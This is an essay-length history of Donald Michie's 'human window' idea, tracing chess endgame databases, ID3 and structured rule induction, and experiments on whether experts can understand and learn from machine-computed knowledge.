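# Donald Michie's "human window": the demand that machine knowledge be comprehensible to people

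## The perfect chess table and the human window, 1977 to 1984

The human window is Donald Michie's name for the range of program designs that a person can understand and carry out in their head. Michie (1923–2007) worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing, directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh from the 1960s, and in the 1980s moved to the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which he had co-founded. From the late 1970s he argued that programs doing important work should fall inside this window, because otherwise the people responsible for them could not check them. He made the argument mostly with chess endgames, the last stage of the game, when few pieces remain. Some endgames are small enough for a computer to solve completely, so a chess master could play against a program that made no mistakes and try to learn from it.

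### Working backwards from checkmate

The solution to such an endgame is an endgame database, a table that gives the result or the best move for every position with a given set of pieces. The computer scientists van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, trace the idea to Thomas Ströhlein's doctoral thesis of 1970 in Munich. The example that matters most here is king and queen against king and rook. Call the side with the queen White. The computation then goes like this:

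1. List every arrangement of the four pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and strike out the illegal ones.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is already checkmated. A programmer can also count a safe capture of the rook as a finish, since king and queen against a bare king is an easy win.
3. Find every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position, and mark it as won.
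4. Find every position with Black to move in which all the legal moves lead to positions marked as won for White, and mark it as lost.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass adds nothing new. White cannot force a win from whatever remains unmarked.

The program also records *d*, the number of moves White still needs to win. With White to move, *d* is one more than the smallest value White can reach; with Black to move, it is the largest value Black can reach. White attacks perfectly by always choosing the minimum, and Black defends perfectly by always choosing the maximum. The programmer never has to define a threat or a plan.

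Four pieces on 64 squares give about 16.8 million placements for each side to move, but most of these repeat one another, because rotating or reflecting the board does not change an ending without pawns. The eight resulting views of the board can always bring one king into a triangle of ten squares in a corner. Six of the ten lie off the long diagonal. The other king has 58 squares available when the first is on one of the three edge squares, and 55 when it is on one of the three inside, which makes 339 pairs. For the four diagonal squares, one remaining reflection reduces 225 pairs to 123. That leaves 462 ways to place the kings. The queen and the rook may go anywhere, so there are 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 entries for each side to move, or 3,784,704 in all. Some of these entries have two pieces on one square, so the total slightly overstates the number of legal positions. With a pawn on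 the board, only the left-right reflection still applies. M. R. B. Clarke's 1977 table for king and pawn against king had 98,304 entries, which is 24 pawn squares times 64 × 64 placements of the kings.

Even a table like this needs checking, because nobody could spot a mistake in the program that fills it by reading the entries. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, reported that the only known way to validate an endgame database was to compare it with a second one built from scratch. They were then building a database for a larger ending, with some hundred million positions. When they moved their software from one make of computer to another, they found discrepancies that took five months to debug.

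### Toronto, 1977

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, brought his table for queen against rook to the Toronto congress of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. The queen's side wins from all but a few special starting positions, and masters could ordinarily count on beating any human defender. The organisers invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to play the queen's side against the table. Neither managed to win, despite many attempts.

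They then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and his program contained nothing at that level, such as the advice that White should now force the enemy king to the edge of the board. Van Emden and Vellino quote a technical report of October 1977 in which Michie wrote that the program "has no conceptual interface". He used "conceptual interface" to mean a layer of shared concepts, like goals and threats, through which a program can explain itself to a person. The phrase appears again in the title of his *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980).

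This is thin evidence, since it involves two players on one occasion and was reported by a man who already had a view of the matter. It does show that the masters' method was incomplete. The method had presumably worked against people because they defended with the same ideas as the attackers. It also shows that the machine held the missing knowledge and that nobody in the room could extract it in usable form. It doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped, because Berliner and Day might have understood the principle of the defence and still miscalculated. It took a longer study, in which the endgame scholar John Roycroft worked on a different ending, to pose that question properly.

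### The two ends and the overlap

A program can play a chess ending perfectly by looking up each position in a table, or by storing only the rules of chess and searching every line of play to the end. Michie (1982) observed in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* that between these extremes lies a spectrum of equally correct programs that differ in how much they calculate and how much they remember. He called one part of this spectrum the "human window", a term that appears in the paper's subtitle, *Rule-based learning and the human window*.

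The definition depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. A program is human-intelligible if a person can understand the reasons for what it does, and human-executable if a person can carry out its steps within the limits of human memory and calculation.

A person can understand how bare rules plus search choose a move, but can't carry out the search. Anyone can check that the rules are right and see that the best move is best because it leads to mate sooner than the others. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) list some rough limits of the human brain, including about seven items in short-term memory and about 18 mental discriminations a second. If each side has 20 moves to consider, looking two moves ahead for both sides means examining 160,000 lines of play. At 18 a second, this would take about two and a half hours, assuming the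 person could keep track of their place. Most positions in the ending are much more than two moves from a finish.

The perfect chess table, by contrast, is executable but not comprehensible. Van Emden and Vellino imagine it printed like a telephone directory, in which anybody could find the position and play the move. This is a generous sense of "executable", since the reader only has to turn pages and no one could memorise the book. The table gives no reason for a move, which may even look wrong to a master.

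The human window is the part of the spectrum where the intelligible and executable ranges overlap. Van Emden and Vellino look for it in two kinds of design. In one, a chess expert divides the ending into a series of smaller games, each with its own goal, and the program searches only as far as the next goal. Michie took this approach with his "Advice Language". In the other, the designer starts from the table, gathers all the positions that call for the same move, and looks for features they share, so that a rule can replace thousands of entries.

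| Design | What it stores | What it calculates | Intelligible? | Executable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of chess with full search | Almost nothing | Every line to the end | Yes | No |
| Goals with short search | Classes of position, each with a goal | A few moves, as far as the goal | Yes | Yes, if the goals are few |
| Rules that name a move | Classes of position, each with a move | Which class a position belongs to | Only if people can recognise the classes | Yes, if the rules are few |
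| Endgame database | Every position | Nothing beyond a look-up | No | Yes, on paper |

The middle rows fall inside the window only if their conditions hold. An expert could split the ending into so many small goals that nobody could keep track of them, even if each made sense. A computer could sort positions by features that are perfectly accurate but mean nothing to a chess player. A given task may therefore have no window at all. Michie accepted this. On van Emden and Vellino's account, he thought the job of machine intelligence was to find out for each task whether a window exists and, if it does, to build the program there. He replaced Turing's question of whether a machine's operation can count as human thought with the question of whether people can follow that operation.

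### The steel mill

All this might be of interest only to chess players. Michie thought that it bore on safety, and chess was meant as the laboratory. His argument comes to something like this:

1. Some automatic systems are important enough that a person must supervise them and be able to overrule them.
2. A supervisor can overrule well only by being able to tell sound behaviour from unsound.
3. To tell the difference, the supervisor has to follow the system's reasons, in familiar concepts and at a manageable speed.
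4. Programs that people write for performance alone do not usually allow this.
5. So designers of such systems must build them inside the human window, even if that costs some performance.

Michie's industrial example was Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company. In a hot-strip mill, a slab of steel runs through a series of rollers, each of which thins it further and so must turn faster than the one before. If the speeds are wrong, the whole line can stop, at great expense. Van Emden and Vellino retell the story from a 1977 *New Scientist* article by Hedley Voysey. Operators first ran the mill by hand. The company wanted better performance and had accurate mathematical models of the process, so it put a computer in charge. The results still disappointed, so the company brought the operators back as supervisors who could override the computer when they suspected a malfunction. The operators could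 not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control, and they tended to step in when it was running more accurately than they could have run it themselves. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

The story fits premises 2 and 4 well, although van Emden and Vellino give no figures for stoppages or output. Premise 3 is more open to challenge. The operators didn't know what normal running looked like once the computer had taken over. They might have learned this from a screen showing each roller's intended speed, or from a few weeks on a simulator, without any change to the control program.

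The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined these remedies in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She agreed that displaying target values can help, but pointed out that operators will not keep watching a screen that rarely shows a failure. If the computer can work out the target values, it can also compare the actual values with them, and then somebody has to check the computer. She also warned that a display well suited to normal running can hide the start of an abnormal condition. Training is limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault and skills decay without use. An operator who was once an expert but has spent years watching may therefore be a novice when something goes wrong and they have to take over.

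On one point she came very close to Michie's human window, though her subject was process control rather than chess. She wrote that if the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods and criteria, "and at a rate, which the operator can follow", even where some other method would be technically better.

But her sentence is conditional, and the rest of her paper gives reasons to doubt that the condition can often be met. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. A computer weighs more factors than a person, and faster, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two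 differ. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Making the program intelligible removes none of these difficulties. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

The Hoogovens case therefore supports Michie's account of the problem better than it supports his remedy. Better displays and more training would probably not have been enough. A comprehensible program would have helped only if the operators had time to follow its reasoning, and they may not have had time in a rolling mill under automatic speed control. The demand that the program itself be comprehensible is strongest where a supervisor must accept or reject individual decisions and has minutes or hours for each one, as in Michie's other example,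 medical diagnosis.

Michie later relaxed the demand somewhat. In 1996, Muggleton and Michie proposed that software should have two layers, a lower one of efficient procedures and an upper one of explicit statements that a user can question while the program runs. The lower layer may stay opaque, but someone then has to make sure that the upper layer describes it accurately. This problem does not arise when the readable rules are the program.

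### The case before the public

Michie presented his views to general readers in 1984 in *The Creative Computer*, written with the journalist Rory Johnston. The title points to his hope that computers could produce knowledge people did not already have. His worry was that such knowledge would be of no use to people in a form like Thompson's table.

In April 1984, Michie presented both sides of the human window to non-specialists in a talk to the Science and Religion Forum in Canterbury, published as *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985). He said that an expert system must give reasons for its advice on demand. A program that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms the human expert can relate to might be a valuable product, but he would not call it an expert system. He described endgame databases as oracles, sources of right answers that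 take a lot of storage, and suggested that a computer might compress them into compact rules by induction from examples. Before accepting the rules, an expert should ask whether she understands them and whether she can check them in her head, which are the two sides of the human window.

He said one can tolerate a black box in some applications, but he drew the line at cases like the control software of nuclear power stations and NORAD, the American system for warning of nuclear attack. In numerous areas, he thought, such software was "already more opaque than is safe", and programs that computers generated cheaply for themselves would make matters worse. He cited a two-year study for the European Economic Community, presumably the work behind *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, the report that he and the chess master Danny Kopec delivered in 1983. He said its findings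 about hand-written programs were "worrying enough", but did not elaborate. The danger he described in Canterbury was plausible, but he cited no accident caused by it. Michie and Hayes-Michie were still making the same claim in 1988, when they added air traffic control to the list. They said it was "dangerous" to hand over critical functions without forms of knowledge that both computers and human brains can interpret.

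### Does economy favour the window?

So far, intelligibility seems to require giving up some performance. Van Emden and Vellino, writing some three decades after Toronto, argued that this sacrifice may be unnecessary. They started from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions convincingly by looking up the replies in a library. Nobody could build such a library for conversation, but Thompson's table is one for a small chess endgame. They agreed with Searle that looking up replies involves no thought, and asked why anyone would choose a different design.

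They concluded that bringing concepts into the ending "saves dollars". Every program that plays queen against rook perfectly can be plotted by the processor cycles it needs and the memory it occupies. The programs that no other program beats on both counts form a curve, with pure search at one end and the table at the other. The curve bows inwards, towards the corner where both are low, because the first changes from either end bring the largest savings for the least sacrifice. When a search program stores results it has already worked out (memoisation, which Michie invented), the first stretch of memory saves a great deal of time and later stretches save less. When the table is compressed, the first savings in memory add little time and later ones add more. The computers that a fixed sum of money will buy form a curve that bows the other way. As the budget rises from nothing, the two curves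 first touch somewhere in the middle, where the designs with goals and classes of position lie.

They admitted that even the cheapest computer on the market could already run every version of this ending, including the full table. The saving exists only in an imaginary market where machines cost almost nothing and can do correspondingly little. For small endgames, then, cost no longer gives designers the expected reason to use concepts.

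They turned instead to the whole game of chess, where both extremes are out of reach. With an estimated 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions at ten bytes each, a full table would need 10<sup>51</sup> bytes, and full search would take far longer than anyone could wait. Every strong chess program therefore has to fall somewhere between the two. This example weakens the argument more than cheap hardware does, because limits on memory and time pushed Deep Fritz, a program of grandmaster strength, to the middle of the spectrum without making it any easier to follow. Van Emden and Vellino themselves say that just showing a grandmaster the program's better move would probably not change the grandmaster's mind. The program could offer convincing reasons only if someone rebuilt it inside the human window.

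The argument goes wrong in its reasoning about the curve. The curve bows because of stored results and compressed tables, neither of which involves chess concepts. A compressed table is smaller than Thompson's but harder to read. At most, the argument shows that the most efficient program is a compromise between memory and calculation, and many such compromises would be impossible for a person to follow.

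Michie's formula treated the best design for a machine separately from what people could understand. In 1982 he wrote that the machine's best balance between calculation and memory depends on their relative costs. Those costs have been falling for decades, while human capacities for both, as Muggleton and Michie noted, do not change. Hardware prices therefore alter which design is cheapest without moving the human window. Anyone who wanted a program inside the window had to design it to fit, starting either from what chess masters could say or from the tables.

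## Turning tables into rules that people can check, 1976 to 1986

### Advice written by hand

Michie's group in Edinburgh started from the knowledge that chess masters could put into words. In his Advice Language of 1976, AL1, a programmer describes an ending as a table of situations, each with goals to aim at. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, traces the design to a 1968 program by Barbara Huberman. Given a goal, the computer looks for a finite tree of moves, with one move chosen for each of its own turns and every legal reply included for each of the opponent's. The goal must hold at the end of every branch. A table entry can also rule out certain moves or set a condition that must hold all the way to the goal. In king and rook against king, for example, the goal might be to shrink the area in which the rook confines the enemy king, on the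 condition that the rook stays safe.

This saves much calculation because, as van Emden and Vellino point out, a search grows exponentially with its depth. With ten moves available at each turn, a search twelve half-moves deep has 10<sup>12</sup> lines to examine, while four searches of three half-moves each have 4,000 in total.

Ivan Bratko, a Slovenian computer scientist who worked with Michie, wrote such a strategy for king and rook against king, and Niblett proved by computer that it was correct. Bratko, Kopec and Michie described the approach in 1978 as a pattern-based way of representing endgame knowledge. The approach did less well when a king and knight had to defend against a king and rook. Bratko's first table for the defender made mistakes, so he wrote a second in 1979. Niblett then built a complete endgame database and found that the second table was wrong too. The masters could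 not simply supply the missing advice, because they found correct play hard themselves, as the database showed. Niblett concluded that any attempt to make the advice correct produced a system that was difficult to extend and "conceptually opaque".

Getting rules from experts was also slow. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michie's group, Shapiro (1983) put the usual rate at one working rule per day of interviews. He cited an estimate that a grandmaster knows some 50,000 patterns. He noted that a pattern is not quite a rule, but at that rate 50,000 rules would take about 200 working years. Experts are much better at supplying examples, and an endgame database consists entirely of examples.

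### Quinlan's ID3

The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan made use of this in ID3, a program for rule induction. He wrote it to solve a problem Michie had set him, which was to decide from features of the position alone whether the knight's side in king and rook against king and knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. ID3 takes examples that someone has already classified and produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. People have to supply the tests, which are called attributes.

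The order of the tests matters, because a poor order gives a large tree. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explains how ID3 chooses. Suppose a set contains *p* examples of one class and *n* of the other. The uncertainty about the class of an example, in bits, is

*I*(*p*, *n*) = −(*p*/(*p*+*n*)) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/(*p*+*n*)) − (*n*/(*p*+*n*)) log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/(*p*+*n*))

This is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0 when only one is present. An attribute *A* divides the set into subsets, the *i*-th of which has *p<sub>i</sub>* and *n<sub>i</sub>* examples of the two classes. The average uncertainty that remains is

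*E*(*A*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ((*p<sub>i</sub>*+*n<sub>i</sub>*)/(*p*+*n*)) *I*(*p<sub>i</sub>*, *n<sub>i</sub>*)

and the information gain is *I*(*p*, *n*) − *E*(*A*). ID3 tests the attribute with the largest gain first, then repeats the calculation inside each subset until every subset holds a single class. The earliest programs in the series used what Quinlan calls a "seat-of-the-pants" measure. He adopted information gain for ID3 at the suggestion of Peter Gacs.

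Shapiro illustrated the program with the question of whether to use an umbrella. The weather is wet, dry or blustery, and a person may or may not be sheltered and may or may not be soaked already. Only one of the twelve possible cases calls for the umbrella, when the weather is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked. The initial uncertainty is *I*(1, 11), or about 0.414 bits. Testing the weather settles the eight dry and blustery cases and leaves four wet ones, with an uncertainty of 0.811 bits. Since these are a third of all cases, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.270 bits and the gain is about 0.143. Testing for shelter alone or soaking alone settles only six cases, for a gain of about 0.089, so the program tests the weather first. Among the wet cases the other two attributes tie, and Shapiro's version takes whichever the user listed first. The finished tree is equivalent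 to the rule "if it is wet, and you are not sheltered, and you are not soaked, use the umbrella; otherwise don't."

With a chess database there are too many examples to handle comfortably at once, so Quinlan put a loop around this procedure:

1. Choose a small working set of examples at random.
2. Build a tree that classifies all of them correctly.
3. Try the tree on all the remaining examples.
4. If it gets some wrong, add a selection of these to the working set and return to step 2.

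Quinlan called the working set the "window", a term unrelated to Michie's human window. He reported that a few rounds were enough to find correct trees for up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 attributes. However, Wirth and Catlett (1988), in *Experiments on the Costs and Benefits of Windowing in ID3*, found that windowing considerably increased computing time in nearly every test and brought no significant benefit. Their advice to avoid it was meant for data with errors, though, and a sound endgame database has none.

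Induction normally involves guessing about cases nobody has seen, but a complete database has no such cases. A tree that gets every entry right is therefore a shorter way of writing the table, and is just as reliable.

A decision tree produced by ID3 might still mean nothing to a chess player. ID3 chooses tests by information gain, which measures how well a test separates the classes, whether or not the test makes sense at that point. With dozens of attributes available, the tree may test for a check, then for stalemate, then for something about the pawn, in an order that corresponds to no plan. Shapiro reported that Quinlan's induced rules ran five times as fast as the best ones written by people, but he described rules from earlier work on induction as opaque to the user. Cendrowska (1987) noted the same concern about the form of ID3's results, when companies had already begun to sell programs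 based on it. Shortness does not help much either. Don Beal's 1977 decision table for king and pawn against king was correct and had only 48 rules, but Shapiro judged it "completely opaque to human inspection".

### Splitting the problem first

Shapiro wanted "brain-compatible" rules, which a person can understand and check mentally, as the human window requires. He thought that people could not understand some programs of his day and could mentally check almost none.

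Shapiro's solution, which he developed with Niblett, was structured induction. An expert names the attributes that bear on the problem. If a programmer can't write a short procedure for an attribute, it becomes a subproblem with its own attributes, which are broken down in the same way. Starting at the lowest level, ID3 induces a small tree for each subproblem, and the tree's answer serves as a single attribute one level up. In his second experiment, Shapiro allowed no more than seven attributes in any tree and tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen. When one attribute grew to 55 lines, he broke it up into a tree.

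He first tried the method on king and pawn against king, with Black to move. Niblett acted as the expert, and a database supplied the right answers. The 83,622 legal positions gave 2,412 different attribute vectors, each listing a position's values on all the attributes. (Another table in the thesis has 1,901.) ID3 needed 304 of these vectors as training examples to build a single correct tree for the undivided problem. When he split the problem into five subproblems and a top level, ID3 needed 60.

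The top tree is easy to follow. It first tests whether the pawn can run to the last rank without help from its king, then whether White can reach one of several standard winning patterns. The last test covers positions where Black can stop either of two winning plans but has no move that stops both. The structured solution took 19.1 milliseconds per position. The 128 unstructured trees took 23.9 on average, though the fastest took 13.9. All of them were correct.

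In this experiment, the tree for whether the pawn can run has 17 nodes, counting both tests and verdicts. Two of its tests only handle odd cases at the edge of the board. Without them, the tree has 13 nodes and is still right for 99.998 per cent of positions, with about two errors in 83,622. Shapiro suggested that for harder problems it may be better to accept a few such errors and keep the rule inside the human window.

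### A rook against a pawn on the seventh rank

For his second experiment, Shapiro chose an ending that none of the books he consulted covered. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White is to move, and the rules must determine whether White can win. The 209,718 legal positions reduce to 3,196 attribute vectors. ID3 needed 175 of these to build an unstructured tree and 61 to build a structured one.

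Since the pawn is about to promote, White fails to win only if Black can delay it and profit from the delay. The experts organised the problem around the kinds of delay. One is the skewer, an attack along a line in which the piece in front must move away and expose the piece behind it. The solution has nine trees on four levels:

| Level | Question the tree answers | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is the position won for White? | 11 |
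| 2 | Is there a simple delay to promoting the pawn? | 11 |
| 2 | Is there a good threat of a delayed skewer? | 13 |
| 3 | Does a threat of checkmate cause a delay? | 11 |
| 3 | Does the white king's presence on a8 cause a delay? | 9 |
| 3 | Does a check to the white king cause a delay? | 15 |
| 3 | Does the threat of a double attack cause a delay? | 14 |
| 4 | Can Black take advantage of a possible skewer? | 13 |
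| 4 | Can Black attack the promotion square soon? | 11 |

The top tree works like a checklist. White wins the 21,391 positions where it can safely capture the rook. Of the rest, a simple delay prevents the win in 43,663 positions, Black's control of the promotion square in another 36,081, stalemate in 48, and the delayed skewer in 101. White wins the remaining 108,434.

No database for this ending existed at first, so people had to supply the answers. Shapiro and two students at the University of Illinois, none of them a strong player, worked out the structure and the first examples in about four weeks. Their rules later proved wrong in 1,918 positions, less than one per cent. Kopec then supplied 263 further positions meant to break the rules, and these exposed 23 faults. After six more weeks, 15 errors remained. By then Shapiro had a database to check against, and he removed them all in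 under two hours.

The comparison also exposed a mistake in the database, whose programmer had overlooked a stalemate that arises when the pawn captures the rook and promotes. Rules that people could read had done part of the job for which Michie and Hayes-Michie thought a second database was necessary.

Making the rules readable made them only slightly larger and slower. Shapiro gave ID3 all 36 basic attributes at once and had it build 50 unstructured trees, all of them correct. These averaged 95.6 nodes, against 108 for the readable version's nine small trees combined, and took 15.5 per cent less computation to run. The readable version was easier to follow because a reader could take in one named question at a time.

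Shapiro also concluded that working from a database made rules harder to read. In the first experiment, whenever two positions had the same attribute values but different results, the programmer could alter an attribute until the conflict disappeared. This made the attributes "cumbersome and internally opaque." In the second, an expert had to recognise each attribute to correct it, so the team kept to ideas that chess players use. The most readable rules came from people's examples, and the database was used only to check them.

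### Did anyone understand the rules?

The evidence on readability is thin, because Shapiro ranked his own products and ran no test in which other people used the rules. He rated unstructured trees built from a database "poor", structured ones built from a database "good" and structured ones built with experts "excellent".

He did show Kopec some explanations. At Michie's suggestion he had built in "self-commenting", which prints each question and its answer as the program works through a position. In one example the program needed twelve basic tests to conclude that White could not win. Kopec compared the full dialogue with a version that gave the reasons before each conclusion and an abridged version, proposed by Bratko, that kept only the four findings on which the verdict depended. Judging from this one example, Kopec, a chess master, preferred the abridged version and thought it promised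 to meet an expert user's needs.

Shapiro's correction of the last 15 errors is better evidence, because it took two hours, and similarly subtle errors had taken about twenty times as long before self-commenting was available. But he had helped to write the program he was correcting. He also rearranged the commentary into a tutorial manual for the ending and wrote that it "could have value as a tutorial aid", but he did not try it on a student.

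The claim that people can check the rules in their heads is weaker still. Shapiro wrote that his results showed people could process decision trees that were linear, meaning each test either gives a verdict or leads to the next test, and no more than about seven tests long. Michie built these limits into a new language, CDL-1, which accepts only such rules. But Shapiro had adopted the limit of seven as a rule of thumb before he began, and he did not time anyone applying the trees in their head. A short tree may also contain a hard test. One test is whether the rook has safe access to the a-file or the eighth rank, which takes the program 31 lines of code to determine. A strong player might see the answer at a glance, but a beginner would have to work it out.

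Self-commenting also showed that a rule could give the right answer for the wrong reason. Shapiro had provided a test for whether White was already checkmated, but ID3 left it out because other tests happened to classify those positions correctly. The program would then explain a lost game by saying that the king was in check and that this delayed the pawn. This makes no difference to a table of results, but Shapiro considered it vital that the reasons be right too. He proposed letting experts require that certain tests appear, or appear in a certain order.

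### Knowing more than one can say

Michie concluded from work of this kind that induction programs can state what experts know but cannot say, an ability he called "superarticulacy" in 1986. Shapiro had already explained the reasoning. A chemical company's specialist in mass spectra may be bad at explaining how to interpret them but can still judge examples correctly, so a program can induce readable rules from those judgements. The masters Shapiro consulted believed that nobody could write a complete set of rules for the ending with the pawn on a7. Shapiro also cited Ryszard Michalski's work on soybean diseases, where induced rules gave more accurate diagnoses than rules obtained by interviewing plant pathologists.

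The chess experiment supports this less well than it seems to. Three modest players had got the rules more than 99 per cent correct before any master saw them. Shapiro said that none of them had known the ending beforehand, and they had mostly worked it out for themselves. He cautiously called this a process of "knowledge creation", which differs from putting a master's unspoken skill into words. Agreement with an expert's verdicts also doesn't show that a rule describes the expert's thinking, because fifty different unstructured trees agreed with every verdict in this ending, and they can't all have described how Kopec saw the board.

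A more basic objection is that people put the readability in by hand. They chose the concepts, named them, arranged them in levels and wrote the questions that the program later printed. Shapiro's own figures partly support this objection. Someone who knows only how often White wins has 0.959 bits of uncertainty about the result of a position, and the structured rules remove all of it. When Shapiro took away the structure and trained 66 trees on the same 61 examples, they were right only 72.1 per cent of the time on average and removed 0.151 bits. He attributed the difference, about 84 per cent of the total, to the structure that the experts had supplied.

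The percentage is only a rough measure, because the 61 examples were the ones that suited the structured trees, and with 175 examples ID3 did well without any structure. Shapiro also allowed that the way ID3 works might explain part of the shortfall. But the unstructured trees still had all 36 attributes that people had designed, so the percentage leaves out the experts' most important contribution, the concepts themselves.

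I think the objection is right about where the readability came from.

 

Induction chose and ordered the tests, discarded unnecessary ones and, most importantly, showed people where their concepts were inadequate. In king and pawn against king, the subproblem for pawns on the edge of the board went through eight rounds of such corrections and grew from four attributes to ten. Niblett wrote a strategy for the same ending by hand and proved it correct, which suggests that people could sometimes manage without induction if they too split the problem into levels. Nobody had managed without induction for the ending with the pawn on a7.

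People had to do more of this work for each new ending until programs could invent useful concepts of their own. Robert Reinke, a student whom Shapiro had taught the method, later produced rules for the same ending with the pawn one file over, on b7. His rules were correct for 94.8 per cent of the 206,424 positions in a database, but wrong for more than 10,000.

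## Experts against the oracle and the ultra-strong criterion, 1984 to 1991

Shapiro's readable rules dealt with endings that people could mostly work out in a few weeks. By 1984 Michie's group also had access to a table for an ending that nobody knew how to win. This raised the question of whether people could learn a subject from a machine if no one had mastered it.

An earlier test of an expert against a database had been encouraging. Nobody had full knowledge of king and rook against king and knight before computers solved it. John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, later claimed to have mastered its winning positions. When Kopec and Niblett tested him against the database in 1980, he played perfectly.

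### Roycroft's two contests

The new ending was king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a position in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king beside it. They wrote that the bishops could not win against this formation, and their verdict remained in textbooks until 1983. Roycroft questioned it in 1972, and at his suggestion Thompson computed the whole ending, about 250 million positions. The bishops win from all but a few of them, though it can take 66 moves.

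Roycroft described his attempt to learn the ending in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), a paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report to the US Army. From October 1984 he could study anything except the table itself. He had endgame books, which were little help, and sample lines of perfect play, a dozen from Thompson and a few from another researcher. His record of his thinking ran to over 200 pages. In January 1985 he said he was ready, and in March and April he played the bishops' side against the table from ten positions. He played under tournament conditions, except that he could analyse on a second board and ignore the rule that limits a game to fifty moves without progress. He then had unlimited access to the table before playing ten new positions.

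| | After private study | After free access to the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions won | 8 | 7 |
| Positions abandoned | 2 | 2 |
| Positions lost to a recording error | 0 | 1 |
| Move efficiency | 38% | 51.4% |

Move efficiency is the number of moves that perfect play would have needed, divided by the number Roycroft took. At 38 per cent he was using about 2.6 moves for each one needed, and at 51.4 per cent about 1.9. The paper inverts the second ratio, presumably by mistake. The recording error came after 105 moves, when he was nine moves from a win. The table's moves reached him by internal telephone, and someone made the wrong move on his board.

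His rate of winning therefore barely changed, and even the first figure is uncertain. Eight wins in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent. His efficiency rose, but the second set of positions was different, and he had already practised in ten long games against a perfect defender. Roycroft also pointed out that, under this measure, his 38 per cent would have been higher if he had abandoned the two failed games at the start. Michie preferred a formula that treats an abandoned game as infinitely long. Roycroft proposed scoring each error by how far it set back the winning plan, but his division of the plan into phases was criticised as subjective.

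The contests had only one subject and two crude measures, but they show that a gifted specialist could usually win an ending that the books had called a draw, even before he had free use of the table. It is unclear how much he then learned from the table.

The concepts he invented are better evidence of what a person can get from perfect play. One obstacle was the "pseudo-fortress", in which Black's king and knight shuffle side by side, within reach of two of the old defensive formations. White counters it with the "box", a block of four squares that the two bishops control together. With bishops on b2 and g2, the box is d4, e4, d5 and e5. To drive Black back, White needs to move the box up one rank. Each bishop can move only on squares of one colour, so the bishop on b2 has to go to g3 and the one on g2 to b3. This explains why perfect play includes bishop moves that seem to lead away from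 the action.

Berliner and Day had wanted an explanation of this kind in Toronto, and a person had now extracted one from a few printed lines, though it didn't cover everything. Roycroft divided the longest wins into five phases and wrote of the "excruciating slowness and mystery" of the fourth. Even after he had free access to the table, he described a bishop retreat as "mysterious" in a position where it was the only best move and a natural king move was slightly inferior.

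He also invented the "depthchart" to display the table. It is a diagram with four of the five pieces in place and a number on every square the fifth could occupy, giving the length of the win from there. A cluster of low numbers is a hint about where to bring the fifth piece. He thought the idea promising but could not use it methodically before the second contest.

In *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* (1987), Michie and Bratko used the same ending as a starting point for thinking about how to produce new knowledge. Michie and Hayes-Michie later cited this article and Roycroft's for the finding that Roycroft had at least partly mastered the ending but could not master all of it. That result persuaded them to look for something harder.

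### Thirteen invitations

They chose king and queen against king and two bishops, another ending where Thompson's table had proved the textbooks wrong. The longest win takes 71 moves. Roycroft sent one such win to thirteen experts, with his five phases of the earlier ending as a model, and asked them to describe the main features of the play in their own words. Michie and Hayes-Michie called all thirteen grandmasters, though only four have that title in their list. Three people replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, but they may also have lacked time.

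The report prints the three accounts without names, and they hardly agree. One correspondent found no phases at all and thought the white king did little. Another saw three stages, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, and held that White cannot win unless the king advances to help the queen.

This third correspondent wrote at the greatest length and with the most doubt. The writer found all the manoeuvres in the analysis familiar, but allowed that the computer might have used unknown ones too, "and that for just this reason I have failed to perceive them." The writer could find no pattern that would tell a player which manoeuvre to use next, and suspected that none existed. Teachers would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary". The computer's most important lesson was that the queen wins unless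 Black reaches one defensive formation known since the 1760s. Players who knew this would at least try to win.

The remark about imaginary patterns is awkward for Michie, because a teacher's story about phases might help a player win without describing anything in the solution. Roycroft's box is better supported, since anyone can check on a board which squares the bishops control.

A single line of play also gives people little to form concepts from. Roycroft had a dozen lines and several months for the easier ending, and the third correspondent wanted more examples. The survey therefore can't show that people are unable to form useful concepts for this ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie nevertheless used the ending as their example of an "ultra-complex domain", a problem for which no effective human concepts exist or experts cannot construct any. They believed industry and the armed forces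 had many such problems, such as interpreting many signals at once or controlling a process with many variables.

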